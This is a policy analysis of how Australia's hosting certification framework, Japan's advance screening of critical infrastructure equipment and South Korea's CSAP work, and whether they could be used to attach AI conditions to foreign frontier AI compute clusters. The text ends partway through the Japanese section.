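# Certification and Advance Screening of Cloud and Data-Centre Providers in Australia, Japan and South Korea, and Their Use for Frontier AI Compute

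## What these regimes are and what hosting AI compute involves

Australia, Japan and South Korea each have a regime for checking suppliers of sensitive computing. Australia's Hosting Certification Framework applies to companies that host sensitive government data. Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure to notify the government before they install important equipment, and to wait while officials review the plan. South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), which a 2026 reform replaces, sets security requirements for cloud services sold to public bodies.

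These regimes protect government data and essential services. They predate the current wave of frontier AI compute, the large clusters of AI chips that companies use to train or run the most capable AI models. Foreign companies now plan such clusters in all three countries. This raises the question of whether a host, the country where the machines are located, could use powers like these to impose AI conditions, which are requirements about the safety or security of the models and their use. For example, a host might want proof that a company can stop thieves from copying a model.

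### Foreign AI compute in the three countries

The biggest Australian case is the Western Downs Digital Park, on farmland about 250 km west of Brisbane. Zerra DC, a Singaporean developer, plans to build four 360-megawatt buildings there, according to w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026). Builders measure these sites in electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, signed a lease at the campus in September 2026. The campus would have a computing load of 1.44 gigawatts, compared with about 1.6 gigawatts in total for the 163 data centres now operating in Australia, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*.

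Published figures for the project vary considerably. Constantin puts its value at around A$32 billion, more than twice w.media's figure from August. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* gives its size as 2.16 gigawatts, which may include cooling and other overheads.

The project also doesn't have permission yet. In late November the Queensland government told the local council to delay its decision by 60 business days, which pushes the ruling into 2027. The state wants to finish a framework for assessing data centres' effects on electricity, water and local communities. An Australian government is therefore already delaying a frontier AI site, but because of its effects on neighbours and the grid, not because of what Anthropic would compute there.

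A second Australian project is more closely connected to government. OpenAI has a memorandum of understanding with NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre operator, for a large cluster at Eastern Creek in Western Sydney, with a first phase expected from late 2027. *Global AI leaders bet on Australia's success*, a page from Austrade, the government's trade and investment agency, lists OpenAI as an anchor customer and says that government, businesses and researchers will get secure computing there for sensitive work.

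In South Korea, SK Telecom is building a data centre in Ulsan with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The partners launched it as a 100-megawatt facility and expect to open it in the second half of 2027. SK Telecom has since announced an expansion to 1 gigawatt, and SK Group's chairman said in September that the planned expansion was nearing 900 megawatts (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). SK puts the investment at about 7 trillion won ($5.2 billion). *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?* (김, 2026) describes Microsoft's plans for another centre in Busan, OpenAI's talks with Samsung and SK, and an agreement between Anthropic and SK Telecom.

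The Korean government wants AI data centres. President Lee Jae Myung toured the Ulsan site on 21 November and said he hoped it would draw further investment from global AI companies, adding that "speed is crucial" in a heated race, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026). A ministry that proposed new conditions on such sites would have to argue against this push for investment and speed.

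Japan's clearest example is still under negotiation. NTT Data, part of the telecoms group NTT, is in advanced talks with Anthropic about a site of up to 500 megawatts on the coast of Osaka Prefecture. The companies hope to sign within fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and to open part of the site in 2028, according to AiSeek's *NTT Plans Up to 1 Trillion Yen Osaka Hub* (2026), which summarises reporting by Nikkei Asia. Foreign investors may also fund data centres without a foreign AI company's involvement. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, is considering investing in a 500-megawatt AI data centre in Akita Prefecture, according to Telecompaper's *Mubadala considers JPY 1 trillion investment in new Akita AI data centre*.

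None of these sites is running yet. A host that wants to settle conditions before the machines arrive has perhaps a year or two, and less in Ulsan, where construction is well under way.

### Who controls what in a hosted cluster

It is easy to talk about "the data centre" as if one company ran it. Usually several do, and each controls a different layer.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who typically controls it |
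|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Site, planning permission, halls, fences and guards | Data-centre provider, often with investment funds as owners |
| Power and cooling | Substations, backup generation, cooling plant | Data-centre provider, together with the grid company |
| Chips and servers | AI chips, the machines that hold them, the network between them | Cloud provider, or an AI developer that brings its own |
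| Control plane | Systems for starting, stopping, updating and monitoring the servers | Whoever operates the servers |
| Tenant | The customer's accounts, data and software | AI developer, or another business renting computing |
| Model | The trained model and the rules for its use | AI developer |

A data-centre provider supplies the lower two layers. SK Telecom has set up a subsidiary for this business, SK Hyper. Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out* describes the subsidiary's work as securing sites, running substations, building power lines and finding customers. A company like this knows who signed the lease, who enters the building and how much electricity each hall draws. It might guess from the electricity use that a very large job is running, but it usually cannot tell what the job is.

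Ownership can be one step further removed. In August 2026, Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, set up Theseus Infrastructure to develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie (2026) announced that its funds and GIC would own the company, with Anthropic as anchor tenant. Theseus will look first at sites in the United States, but the arrangement is easy to copy elsewhere. An official who contacts the owner of such a site will reach an investment fund rather than the AI developer.

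A cloud provider rents out computing that it operates itself. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, operate globally and are called hyperscalers. Amazon promised A$20 billion over five years for data centres in Melbourne and Sydney, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Amazon data centre investment in Australia*. Because a cloud provider runs the control plane, it knows how many chips each customer is using and for how long, and it can cut a customer off. Encryption and contract terms may still prevent it from reading what the customer computes.

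The AI developer trains the model, decides who may use it and writes the safeguards. It knows by far the most about safety, but its only legal presence in the host country may be a lease.

One company can hold several of these roles. Google, for example, develops models and also rents out computing. Other projects seem to lack one of the roles. For Western Downs, Constantin names a developer of buildings, a financial backer and a tenant, but no cloud provider. If Anthropic installs and operates its own servers there, a rule written for companies that sell cloud services would cover it only if read broadly.

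AiSeek puts the construction cost in Osaka at up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.3 billion), but expects the total to reach several trillion yen once the site has large numbers of AI servers. A regime that applies only to the building therefore covers the smaller part of the investment.

Location matters less for the control plane than for the rest, because engineers can operate a cluster from another country. A host country may therefore have the whole building on its soil and still depend on people abroad to explain what is happening inside it. For public-sector work, South Korea's certification requires cloud operations staff to be in the country, according to *South Korea's Cloud Service Restrictions* by ITIF, an American think tank that criticises such rules as trade barriers.

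### Training a model and running it

To train a model, software processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Frontier training takes thousands of chips working in close coordination, often for weeks or months. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. A developer can spread inference over many sites and will often want some of them near its users.

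Training a model and running it for customers call for different conditions. A government worried about what a new model might be able to do would want to know about training before anyone uses the model. Misuse by customers depends on how the developer runs the model. Theft is a concern in both cases because the weights have to be on the machines, and anyone who copies them has the model.

Many sites both train models and run them for customers. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and reinforcing what works, so a good part of a training run now consists of running the model. A developer can also switch chips from serving customers to training a successor model by changing the software, without new equipment or a new contract. Officials who learn about a cluster only when it is installed will not find out about the switch, and the data-centre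 provider may not either.

### Three kinds of lever

The regimes differ in what triggers the government's powers, and for AI this difference matters more than the number of requirements.

A provider has to meet certification requirements only if it wants to sell to a certain buyer, usually the government. The Australian Government's *Framework overview* limits Australia's regime to data-centre and cloud providers that deliver hosting to government customers. Its highest level is open only to providers that let the government specify conditions on ownership and control. South Korea's CSAP works on the same principle, with tiers that depend on how sensitive the work is.

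A plan to install equipment can trigger advance screening even if nothing is being sold to the government. In Japan, a company that the government has named a designated operator, such as an electricity supplier or a bank, must submit its plan before it installs certain critical equipment or outsources the maintenance, and then wait, normally for 30 days. If the minister concludes that someone is highly likely to misuse the equipment to disrupt the service, the minister can recommend or order changes, as the Cabinet Office's *System for Ensuring Stable Provision of Specified Essential Infrastructure Services* (2025) explains.

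Designation by statute ties duties to a company's legal status. Parliament defines a class of company, a minister names its members, and the duties last as long as a company stays on the list. The Japanese Act also includes a modest version of this. Designated operators must report a change of name or address even when they are not buying equipment, and can be required to supply reports showing that they still meet the criteria for designation. A fuller version could put continuing duties on the operators of very large AI clusters, which would also cover a change of use that involves no purchase.

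### Four questions to ask of each regime

The first is who the rules cover. Japan's Cabinet Office listed 15 sectors in April 2025, including electricity, water, credit cards and telecommunications. Cloud services and data centres were not listed as separate sectors. A cluster that Anthropic rents in Osaka for its own models does not look like equipment for supplying water or clearing payments, even if the landlord belongs to a telecoms group.

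The two Australian projects differ in how likely they are to trigger certification, although both involve an American AI company and an outside data-centre operator. Eastern Creek is meant to serve government among other customers, so certification could well apply to at least part of it. Western Downs could run at full power for years without a government customer, in which case the framework would not apply to it.

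All the existing regimes set requirements about the supplier: who owns and manages it, where its staff and data are, and how it secures its systems. Some of these requirements can be applied to AI with little change, since a company that cannot control access to its server halls cannot protect a model's weights either. Whether a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities is a different kind of question, which a data-centre provider could not answer even if it were willing.

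Finally, the regimes differ in what follows a breach. An Australian provider certified at the middle level faces financial penalties if its ownership or control changes. The government set these penalties with the cost of moving government data elsewhere in mind, so they may do little to deter a company whose main tenant is paying for a gigawatt of capacity. Losing the certificate matters to a provider only to the extent that it values government business. Japan's minister can issue an order even to a company that wants nothing from the state.

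A purely voluntary agreement has no legal consequences. Anthropic was the first AI company to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Australian Government, under which it is to work with the country's AI Safety Institute. By its own terms, the memorandum is a statement of intent and "is not intended to have legal effect".

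## Australia's Hosting Certification Framework and its ownership conditions

The Hosting Certification Framework mainly addresses the risk that a company holding government data ends up with an owner the government doesn't trust. This had already happened with Global Switch, which held government data at its data centre in Ultimo, in central Sydney. Chinese investors took control of the company over three years from 2016, and the government decided to move its data out. Agencies missed their first deadline, in September 2020, and the government extended it to July 2022, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Brookes's *A cloud hangs over Amazon data certification* puts the reported cost of leaving at around A$500 million.

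Certified providers accept limits on changes to their ownership. If they break those limits and the government has to move its data again, they must pay the government.

### From "sovereign" to "strategic"

The government set out the principles in its Whole-of-Government Hosting Strategy in March 2019. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the strategy proposed two levels of certification for data centres: "certified sovereign", which carried the ownership and control conditions, and "certified assured", which relied on financial penalties or incentives.

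In March 2021 the Digital Transformation Agency, which then handled this policy, published the framework itself and renamed the upper level "Certified Strategic". Its announcement, *Release of the Hosting Certification Framework*, kept practically the same definition. The agency probably dropped "Sovereign" because the word misleadingly suggests an Australian-owned company. The upper level depends on whether a provider accepts government conditions on its ownership, which a foreign subsidiary can also do. By August 2021 the agency had certified Equinix Australia and Fujitsu Australia, the local arms of an American and a Japanese group, at that level (Moore, 2021, *Three companies added to list of ‘Certified Strategic’ data centre providers*).

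Sovereignty is still one of the framework's aims, meaning the government's control over its own data, which doesn't require a supplier to be Australian. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible in 2021, said this included "knowing how, where and when data is stored and transmitted", along with more assurance about a provider's operations and supply chain.

### A policy without an Act

The certification framework works through government policy and contracts. It has no Act of Parliament behind it, as Brookes pointed out. The Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security rules for its own agencies, requires them to buy certified hosting for sensitive government data, systems that serve the whole government, and systems classified PROTECTED, the level below SECRET. The government added this requirement in an amendment recorded in the Department of Home Affairs' *Policy amendment*.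 Providers sign a contract called the Deed of Certification.

When the duty took effect on 30 June 2022, dozens of companies were still waiting for a decision, some reportedly for more than six months. The agency had planned to cover all existing contracts but narrowed the scheme to new contracts and extensions, and it let government agencies request exemptions for providers whose applications were pending. It also exempted companies that sell software as a service (software that customers use over the internet) until the next version of the policy, according to Brookes, in *Cloud giants certified while others wait on sovereignty scheme*.

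That last exemption, which is still in place, would probably cover an AI developer that sells agencies access to a model, because the developer looks more like a software supplier than a host. Certification would then apply to whoever runs the underlying servers.

The Digital Transformation Agency consulted on whether to widen the framework's scope and expected the consultation to run until April 2023. On 1 May 2023, responsibility for the framework moved to the Department of Home Affairs as part of a transfer of cyber security policy described in the department's *Safeguarding Australian Government data*. Home Affairs has since been the Certifying Authority, the body that decides on certification.

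### Three levels, one of them empty

Each agency chooses the level it needs from its own risk assessment.

| Level | Protection against a change of owner | Exit costs after a breach | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The government can specify ownership and control conditions | Provider pays all reasonable costs | Agencies at higher risk, or that want extra protection |
| Assured | Financial penalties discourage changes | Provider pays up to a cap | Low-risk agencies with data that needs no extra protection |
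| Uncertified | Minimal | The framework adds nothing to the ordinary contract | Non-sensitive data |

The Department of Home Affairs expects most agencies to want Strategic hosting (*Government Customers*). Providers seem to expect the same, since the department's official list, *Certified Service Providers*, had no Assured providers in May 2026. The capped version of the penalty therefore has little practical effect.

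The department also exempts strategic providers from the separate risk management program that the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires. This exemption could be valuable to a large provider even if its government business is small.

### What a provider has to show

An applicant registers its interest and receives a pack containing the Deed, a declaration, a non-disclosure agreement and a set of control objectives. After it signs and returns these, assessors collect documents, hold workshops and may inspect the site. This takes three to six months on average, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification steps*. The department publishes only the names of the companies that pass.

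A certificate covers particular services at particular buildings, so a certified company can also own buildings that no assessor has examined. For example, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Certificate of Hosting Certification* for AUCloud, an Australian cloud provider, gives a separate identification number to the company's cloud service at each of five facilities. Agencies ask for the number when they buy the service.

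The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification Framework (HCF) Application and Readiness Guide* sets an ownership standard for a company and some of its contractors, but requires only an account of the risks for much of what the company depends on.

| Matter | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the company | Show that "low-risk entities" own the majority |
| Control, strategy and direction | Show that the people in control make decisions consistent with Australia's interests |
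| Guards, cleaners and technical maintenance | Show that low-risk entities own and control the suppliers |
| Buildings, land and core infrastructure | Disclose risks in who owns and controls them |
| Monitoring systems | Assess the risks in who owns them |
| Supply chain, including water, gas and back-up power | Show that foreign suppliers pose no risk, and how the provider manages risks |

A data-centre provider can rent its land from someone who would not qualify as an owner, as long as it discloses the risk and Home Affairs accepts it. This flexibility is hard to avoid because few providers own their power station or water supply.

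The guide doesn't define "low-risk", list acceptable countries, or set a percentage limit on foreign shareholders beyond the majority test. Officials judge each company individually, so they can easily accept a trusted foreign owner, but their decisions are hard for outsiders to predict.

### Staff and remote support

Anyone who works unescorted in the secured areas of a certified facility needs a security clearance. Key staff and other relevant personnel need Negative Vetting Level 1, which is one step above Baseline, the entry-level clearance. Cleaners and other ancillary workers need at least Baseline to move around the facility unescorted. Escorts need Baseline for the general facility and Negative Vetting Level 1 for the secured areas.

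Remote access by engineers is a harder problem, especially for hyperscalers. The guide requires a provider to show how it manages access by remote support workers "within and outside of Australia". Providers can therefore use support staff abroad if Home Affairs is satisfied with the controls, which is not possible in South Korea's public-sector cloud.

The guide has no separate entry for the control plane. The closest entries cover remote support and monitoring systems. A host that wanted to know who could shut down or reconfigure an AI cluster from overseas would have to ask much more detailed questions.

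### Certified enclaves

A data-centre provider can have a whole building certified or only an enclave, a section with its own perimeter that meets the government's physical security standards. Most choose an enclave, and the May 2026 list contains 38 enclaves and 21 complete facilities, as well as 16 cloud services. Cloud providers may use only facilities and enclaves that are certified or that assessors have fully examined and found to meet the requirements.

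Enclaves let one building serve both government and commercial tenants, and they also limit how far certification extends. The provider must show how it keeps government data separate from other data, and must screen its customers well enough to exclude people under Australian sanctions. Beyond that, the published requirements barely cover what commercial tenants outside the enclave are computing.

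All 13 NEXTDC sites on the list are enclaves. The list does not include the site NEXTDC plans for OpenAI at Eastern Creek. If NEXTDC certifies that site as an enclave too, the certificate could cover a government section but not OpenAI's own halls.

### The Deed and Relevant Changes

A certification doesn't expire. The provider keeps it by filing an annual declaration, reporting its government contracts twice a year, undergoing reviews and disclosing what the Deed calls a Relevant Change. Home Affairs describes five kinds:

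- changes in the board, management, personnel or subcontractors
- changes in strategic direction, ownership or operations
- changes in security measures or procedures
- a sale or disposal of land in Australia
- a transfer, assignment or disposal of a lease or other real estate

A catch-all after these five covers any other circumstance that may harm security or operations. The provider must disclose both past and upcoming changes that may adversely affect the government.

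Under the framework's 2021 terms, a provider needs approval for a Relevant Change, and the certifying agency decides at its sole discretion, so the provider has little ground to contest a refusal. If the provider makes the change anyway, the government can terminate the arrangement and recover the cost of moving government systems to another provider. Some local companies told Brookes in 2021 that this discretion made the policy almost unworkable, because officials could decide that a risk was serious enough to put a provider in breach and make it pay those costs.

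Suppose a company called Example Hosting has three government agencies in a certified enclave and rents the rest of its building to an AI developer for A$300 million a year. A foreign fund offers to buy 60% of the company. Example Hosting reports the offer, Home Affairs refuses to approve it, and the owners sell anyway. The agencies have to leave. They spend A$9 million on moving and testing their systems, A$6 million on running the old and new sites side by side, and A$5 million on replacement equipment, for a total of A$20 million. One agency also buys a A$4 million upgrade it had wanted for years.

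At the Strategic level, Example Hosting would owe the A$20 million, though it could fairly argue that the upgrade was not a reasonable exit cost. At the Assured level, with its liability capped at A$8 million, it would owe that amount and the government would pay the other A$12 million. The AI tenant's rent would cover Example Hosting's bill in about 24 days at the Strategic level and 10 at the Assured level.

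The deterrent therefore depends on how much data the government has stored with a provider. It had a lot at Global Switch, where a bill of A$500 million would have been about a quarter of the Sydney site's later sale price, enough to make most buyers reconsider.

The list of Relevant Changes also reflects its drafters' concerns. A data-centre provider that assigned a lease to an AI developer might have to disclose this as a property transaction. But if the developer later switched its chips from answering customers' requests to training a new model, none of the five kinds of change would obviously apply. Officials would have to rely on the catch-all and argue that the switch put security or operations at risk.

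### American hyperscalers at the highest level

How strict "ownership control" is in practice depends on how officials treat companies whose owners they cannot influence, most clearly the American hyperscalers. AWS received Strategic certification in October 2021, and Microsoft followed before the end of the year. Oracle, IBM and then Google were certified in 2022, according to iTnews' *Google Cloud joins AWS, Azure in gov data sovereignty scheme*. All five were still on the list in May 2026.

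None of these companies became Australian or sold its local business to Australians. Their certification only makes sense if Home Affairs, and the Digital Transformation Agency before it, judged their American parents to be low-risk. That judgement is reasonable for owners from an allied country, but it doesn't give the Australian Government control over them.

The public also can't check what the companies promised. Brookes reported that some early certifications rested on undertakings, meaning promises to reach full compliance later, and that people in the industry understood AWS's certification to be one of them. AWS declined to answer questions. The agency refused to publish providers' undertakings, and a freedom-of-information request for AWS's failed. Vault Cloud, a small Canberra company certified on the same day, published its own, which required it to obtain a further security standard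 and get clearances for its board and its non-operational managers. There is no public evidence of whether AWS made a similar promise about its board.

When AWS was certified, it was known to be using the Global Switch site in Sydney, which government departments were still trying to leave. AWS may have kept government work in other buildings or promised to move, but nobody outside the process can tell without seeing its undertakings.

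The government's bargaining position was also weaker than it appears from the Deed. Its contract with AWS had grown from A$39 million to more than A$283 million in two years, and Australian agencies depended heavily on the company. Amazon later promised to invest A$20 billion, about 70 times the value of that contract. A government that relies this heavily on a supplier will hesitate to terminate, even when the supplier has agreed to pay for the move.

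### SYD1, from exclusion to certification

The old Global Switch site in Ultimo is now called SYD1, a name that another provider, AirTrunk, uses for a different site. It is the closest case to an experiment on ownership, because it changed owners without changing location.

Australia had already imposed conditions on its foreign owners. When the investors acquired their majority of Global Switch in 2016, Australia's foreign investment authorities required the Australian business to operate separately. From December 2016 it was a ring-fenced, standalone company. Global Switch had the economic benefit of the business, while its former owner kept legal ownership, according to Allens (2024), the law firm that advised on the later sale.

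The arrangement didn't satisfy the government as a customer. In 2020 it banned agencies from using the site over data security concerns, according to Reuters' *HMC Capital to buy data centre group Global Switch Australia* (2024). Moving out was still difficult, and although the Defence Department got its classified data out on time, it signed a five-year extension in 2021 to finish moving the rest.

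In October 2024 HMC Capital, an Australian asset manager, agreed to buy the Australian business for about A$2 billion. The steel manufacturer Jiangsu Shagang had controlled it until then, according to How's *China-linked investors offload Sydney data centre for $2b*. HMC put the site into DigiCo, a new listed property trust, which completed the purchase in December. DigiCo then upgraded security and technology at the site with Thales Australia, the local arm of a French defence group. By August 2025 it had Strategic certification.

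According to GovTechReview's *Sydney data centre granted Certified Strategic status* (2025), DigiCo presented this as the first time business and government had worked together to return critical national infrastructure to Australian operation and management. Home Affairs lists SYD1 as an enclave, although the company's announcement reads as if the whole data centre is certified.

Both the owner and the security of SYD1 changed between the ban and the certificate, so the case can't prove that ownership alone decided the outcome. But eight years of ring-fencing under an owner the government distrusted did not bring its agencies back, while a new owner could win certification within a year. This suggests that officials use ownership conditions to keep a trusted owner in place, and don't expect the conditions to make an untrusted owner safe.

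AirTrunk, by comparison, changed owners while it was already certified. In September 2024 a group led by Blackstone, an American investment company, announced that it would buy AirTrunk from Macquarie Asset Management and its co-investors for about A$24 billion. MinterEllison's *M&A and digital assets in Australia* explains that the deal needed foreign investment approval. In May 2026 three AirTrunk sites were still on the certified list, as whole facilities, so a provider can keep Strategic status after being sold to a foreign-led group. Home Affairs hasn't said publicly what, if anything, it asked for in return.

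### What the conditions can do about a foreign parent

The framework is most useful for protecting the government from unexpected changes at a provider. A certified provider must warn the government about a planned sale, a new board or a change of subcontractor while officials can still object. Clearance and escort requirements make it harder for a foreign owner to send someone into the server halls. If the relationship breaks down, the Deed requires the provider to pay the reasonable cost of leaving.

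The framework does not give Australia a vote in a provider's parent company. Amazon's shareholders can replace its board or break up the company without the Australian government's approval. The government could treat the result as a breach by the certified provider, stop using that provider and bill it for the costs, but it could not reverse the shareholders' decision.

Foreign legal orders are even harder to address. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A contract with the Australian Government cannot cancel that duty, but it can make compliance technically difficult. If an Australian agency encrypts its data and keeps the keys, the company can hand over only files it cannot read. The readiness guide requires providers to show how they protect data in storage,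 in transit and during processing. Protection is weakest during processing because software normally has to decrypt data to use it. When AWS was certified, it said customers were responsible for securing their applications and data, including by encryption.

Encryption does not protect against an order to stop providing a service. If a foreign government ordered a parent company to cut off a customer or switch off a system, and the company's engineers could do so from abroad, Australia's remedy would be to recover its costs afterwards.

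Opinions differ on how well certification protects against foreign control. Macquarie Government tells customers in *PSPF Direction on Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*, its guide to the government's order on the subject, that Home Affairs regards Strategic providers as an effective way to handle such risks. The company has an obvious interest in this view, since it belongs to a certified Australian provider (unrelated to the Macquarie investment group). The Digital Transformation Agency seems less sure. In August 2026 it published new principles for the government's largest technology contracts, which require major suppliers to demonstrate greater protection against foreign jurisdictional control, as Telecompaper reported in *Australia tightens sovereignty requirements for major technology contracts*. The principles are separate from hosting certification, and the agency would have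 had less reason to write them if certification already dealt with the problem.

### The unfinished reform

Home Affairs began to overhaul the framework in July 2025, when it asked providers and other interested parties to comment on a draft of a new policy. The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification Framework Invitation to Consultation* (2025) set out eight areas of reform. The most important for enforcement were:

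- periodic audits and better incident reporting
- a graduated set of sanctions, with incentives for good compliance
- a revised Deed, which would remain the framework's main legal instrument

Graduated sanctions would fill a gap, because the government's main threats under the present terms are termination and a demand for exit costs. Both are drastic, and termination also hurts the agency. Smaller penalties would be easier to use against a provider that files its reports late or fails to report a new subcontractor. None of the eight areas mentions AI, and the department's aim of simplifying certification leaves little obvious room for a new subject.

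The Department of Home Affairs planned to consult on the policy, then amend the Deed, and then move existing providers to the new system. It announced in *Service Providers* that it was pausing registrations from 3 November 2025 until the reforms were complete. Companies already certified kept their status but could no longer apply for supplementary assessments.

The second phase became public in April 2026, with a six-week consultation on a standard Deed. Only existing certified providers could take part, according to *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* (Gliddon, 2026). AI developers and companies planning new AI campuses therefore had no formal say on the contract they might later have to sign. Home Affairs said that a standard Deed would make the obligations more consistent. This implies that the current Deeds differ between providers,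 which would fit with the undisclosed undertakings of 2021.

On 1 July 2026 the Department of Home Affairs issued the 2026 edition of the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). The department's *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) lists a change that "enables future reforms to the Hosting Certification Framework", which shows that the main reforms were still to come. The Australian Government Architecture's policy catalogue entry, *Hosting certification framework*, still presented the existing framework as current that month, and Home Affairs does not appear to have announced a final Deed since.

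As of December 2026, the three-level 2021 framework still applies to the companies already in it, and the Department of Home Affairs has given no date for reopening it to others. Adding a site probably counts as a supplementary assessment. If so, NEXTDC cannot start certifying a government enclave at Eastern Creek until Home Affairs finishes the reform, and the assessment would normally take another three to six months.

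## Japan's advance screening of critical infrastructure equipment

Japan's screening rules bind the company that runs an essential service, such as a bank or a grid operator, although the government usually worries most about that company's suppliers. Suppliers, including foreign cloud companies, have to provide information about themselves, which lets officials examine them closely, but the minister can give orders only to the operator.

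The rules form Chapter III (Articles 49 to 59) of the Economic Security Promotion Act, according to an unofficial English translation by the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan (2022). The Cabinet approved guidelines for the chapter in April 2023, ministers named the first designated operators that November, and screening began on 17 May 2024. Parliament amended the Act in 2026, and the government has been revising its guidelines, ministerial orders and official Q&A to match, according to *経済安全保障説明会のご案内* (2026), a Cabinet Office notice of briefings for companies. The Cabinet Office's detailed guides date from April 2025, so some forms and thresholds may have changed.

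### From sectors to individual systems

Parliament lists the broad sectors in the Act, and there have been 15 since ports were added in April 2025. The Cabinet then chooses specific businesses within each sector. In electricity, for example, the Cabinet of Japan's *Order for Enforcement of the Act* (2022) covers generation, transmission and distribution but not retail sales. The responsible ministry sets size thresholds for operators and lists the equipment that counts as a "specified critical facility". The minister then designates the operators that meet the thresholds and publishes their names.

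A ministry can change a threshold or add equipment by amending its own order. A new sector needs an Act of Parliament.

| Business | Threshold for designation | Critical facility |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | Capacity of 500,000 kilowatts or more | Output control units |
| Water supply | More than 1 million people served | Monitoring and control systems for purification |
| Railways | 1,000 km or more of line | Train operation control systems |
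| Messaging | 60 million or more users, with use for public services | Messaging facilities |
| Banking | Deposits of 10 trillion yen or more, or 10 million accounts, or 10,000 cash machines | Deposit and fund transfer systems |
| Credit cards | 10 million or more cardholders and 4 trillion yen or more in yearly transactions | Payment approval systems |

Most of the thresholds are meant to capture the bulk of a market, or operators that nobody could quickly replace. The water ministry chose a threshold of 1 million people because neighbouring areas could not provide emergency supplies to a larger population. The cash-machine threshold presumably explains why Seven Bank and Lawson Bank, which run machines in convenience stores, are listed alongside much larger banks such as Mizuho and MUFG.

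Japan's Cabinet Office gives no total for designated operators, but its tables list roughly 200 companies and public bodies as of early 2025, including 17 banks and ten telecoms companies. The tables do not yet list any port operators. They include several NTT companies, but not NTT Data, which is negotiating to host Anthropic in Osaka.

Even a designated company has to notify the government only about the systems its ministry has listed. For telecoms companies, these are mostly systems that switch and control communications or manage subscribers. A hall of AI chips rented to a foreign developer performs none of these functions.

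### What an operator has to notify

An operator has to file a plan only when another company supplies its critical facilities, or when it outsources maintenance, management or operation that the ministry has listed as critical.

Replacing a critical facility or changing its functions counts as a new installation. Renewing a maintenance contract counts as a new contract, even if the renewal is automatic. Equipment already running in May 2024 was therefore not screened, but each contract for maintaining it is reviewed when it comes up for renewal. Newly designated operators have six months before the screening duty applies to them.

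The Cabinet exempts equipment that an operator buys from its own subsidiary or from a public body. The exemption doesn't apply if the subsidiary incorporates critical equipment from an outside company, so a bank can't avoid screening by buying a foreign system through its technology subsidiary.

In an emergency, an operator can install equipment first and notify the government afterwards. The operator must show that its service was in difficulty or soon would be, that it had not caused the problem to avoid screening, that it had to act urgently, and that it had no suitable alternative.

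"Installation" means the point at which the equipment becomes available for the service. An operator can therefore sign the contract and build the system before the review ends, as long as it doesn't put the system into use. In the official flow chart, the contract comes before the notification. An operator that signs early risks a later objection from the minister.

### The review, step by step

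The normal 30-day wait starts when the minister receives the plan. The minister can shorten the wait if the plan is too small or routine to need a review. The minister can also extend it to up to four months from receipt, and can end an extension early if officials find no high risk.

The ministry doesn't accept a plan until the paperwork is in order. Japan's Cabinet Office gives the example of an operator that files on 20 August for a launch on 1 September without first speaking to the ministry. Officials send the plan back because of formal errors, and the operator misses its launch date. In the recommended version, the operator shows the ministry a draft, corrects it after two rounds of checks, and files on 10 July.

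These informal consultations probably settle many difficult cases, because an operator that hears of an objection at the draft stage can change its supplier before submitting anything the minister could reject.

If the review shows a high risk, the minister starts with a recommendation, after consulting the Prime Minister and the heads of other relevant agencies. The minister can recommend that the operator change the plan, take other protective measures or halt the project. The operator has ten days to accept, or to refuse with reasons. An operator that accepts changes can file an amended plan and go ahead without waiting for the rest of the period.

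The minister can turn the recommendation into an order if the operator doesn't answer or refuses without good grounds. At this stage, the order must also come before the waiting period ends. Within the normal 30 days, the minister would have to make the recommendation by about day 20 to leave time for a reply and an order. In a contested case, the minister would almost certainly extend the period.

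After a system goes live, the minister can still recommend an inspection, a change of maintenance contractor or other measures if the international situation or other circumstances change and the risk of misuse becomes high. An order can follow as before, but without the deadline. This power applies only to systems for which the operator has filed a plan or an emergency notification, so it doesn't cover old equipment that nobody has screened.

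Anyone who installs a critical facility without notifying the government, gives false information in a plan, or disobeys an order can face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen (about $6,300) under Article 92 of the Act. Lesser breaches, such as refusing an inspection or failing to report a later change, carry fines of up to 300,000 yen, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan's translation. A court can fine the company as well as the employee responsible.

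These fines are trivial for a large bank. Its managers may worry more about the threat of prison and the minister's power to keep an expensive new system switched off.

### The legal test

The minister must decide whether someone is highly likely to use the equipment from outside Japan to interfere with the stable provision of the essential service.

The test is narrower than a general judgement about national security. A careless Japanese supplier with no foreign connection would not meet it, and a threat that leaves the service running would not either. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a bank's customer records without disrupting its services, the theft alone would not be the kind of interference the Act describes. The same reasoning would apply to the theft of an AI model's weights.

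A foreign supplier doesn't automatically fail. Under the Cabinet's guidelines, officials consider:

- whether a supplier, contractor or subcontractor is under strong foreign influence
- whether the operator has assessed the risk of misuse and taken suitable measures
- whether the suppliers have a record of vulnerable products, poor maintenance, or breaches of Japanese law or international standards
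- any other relevant information, such as past involvement in disruption aimed at Japan, its allies or like-minded countries

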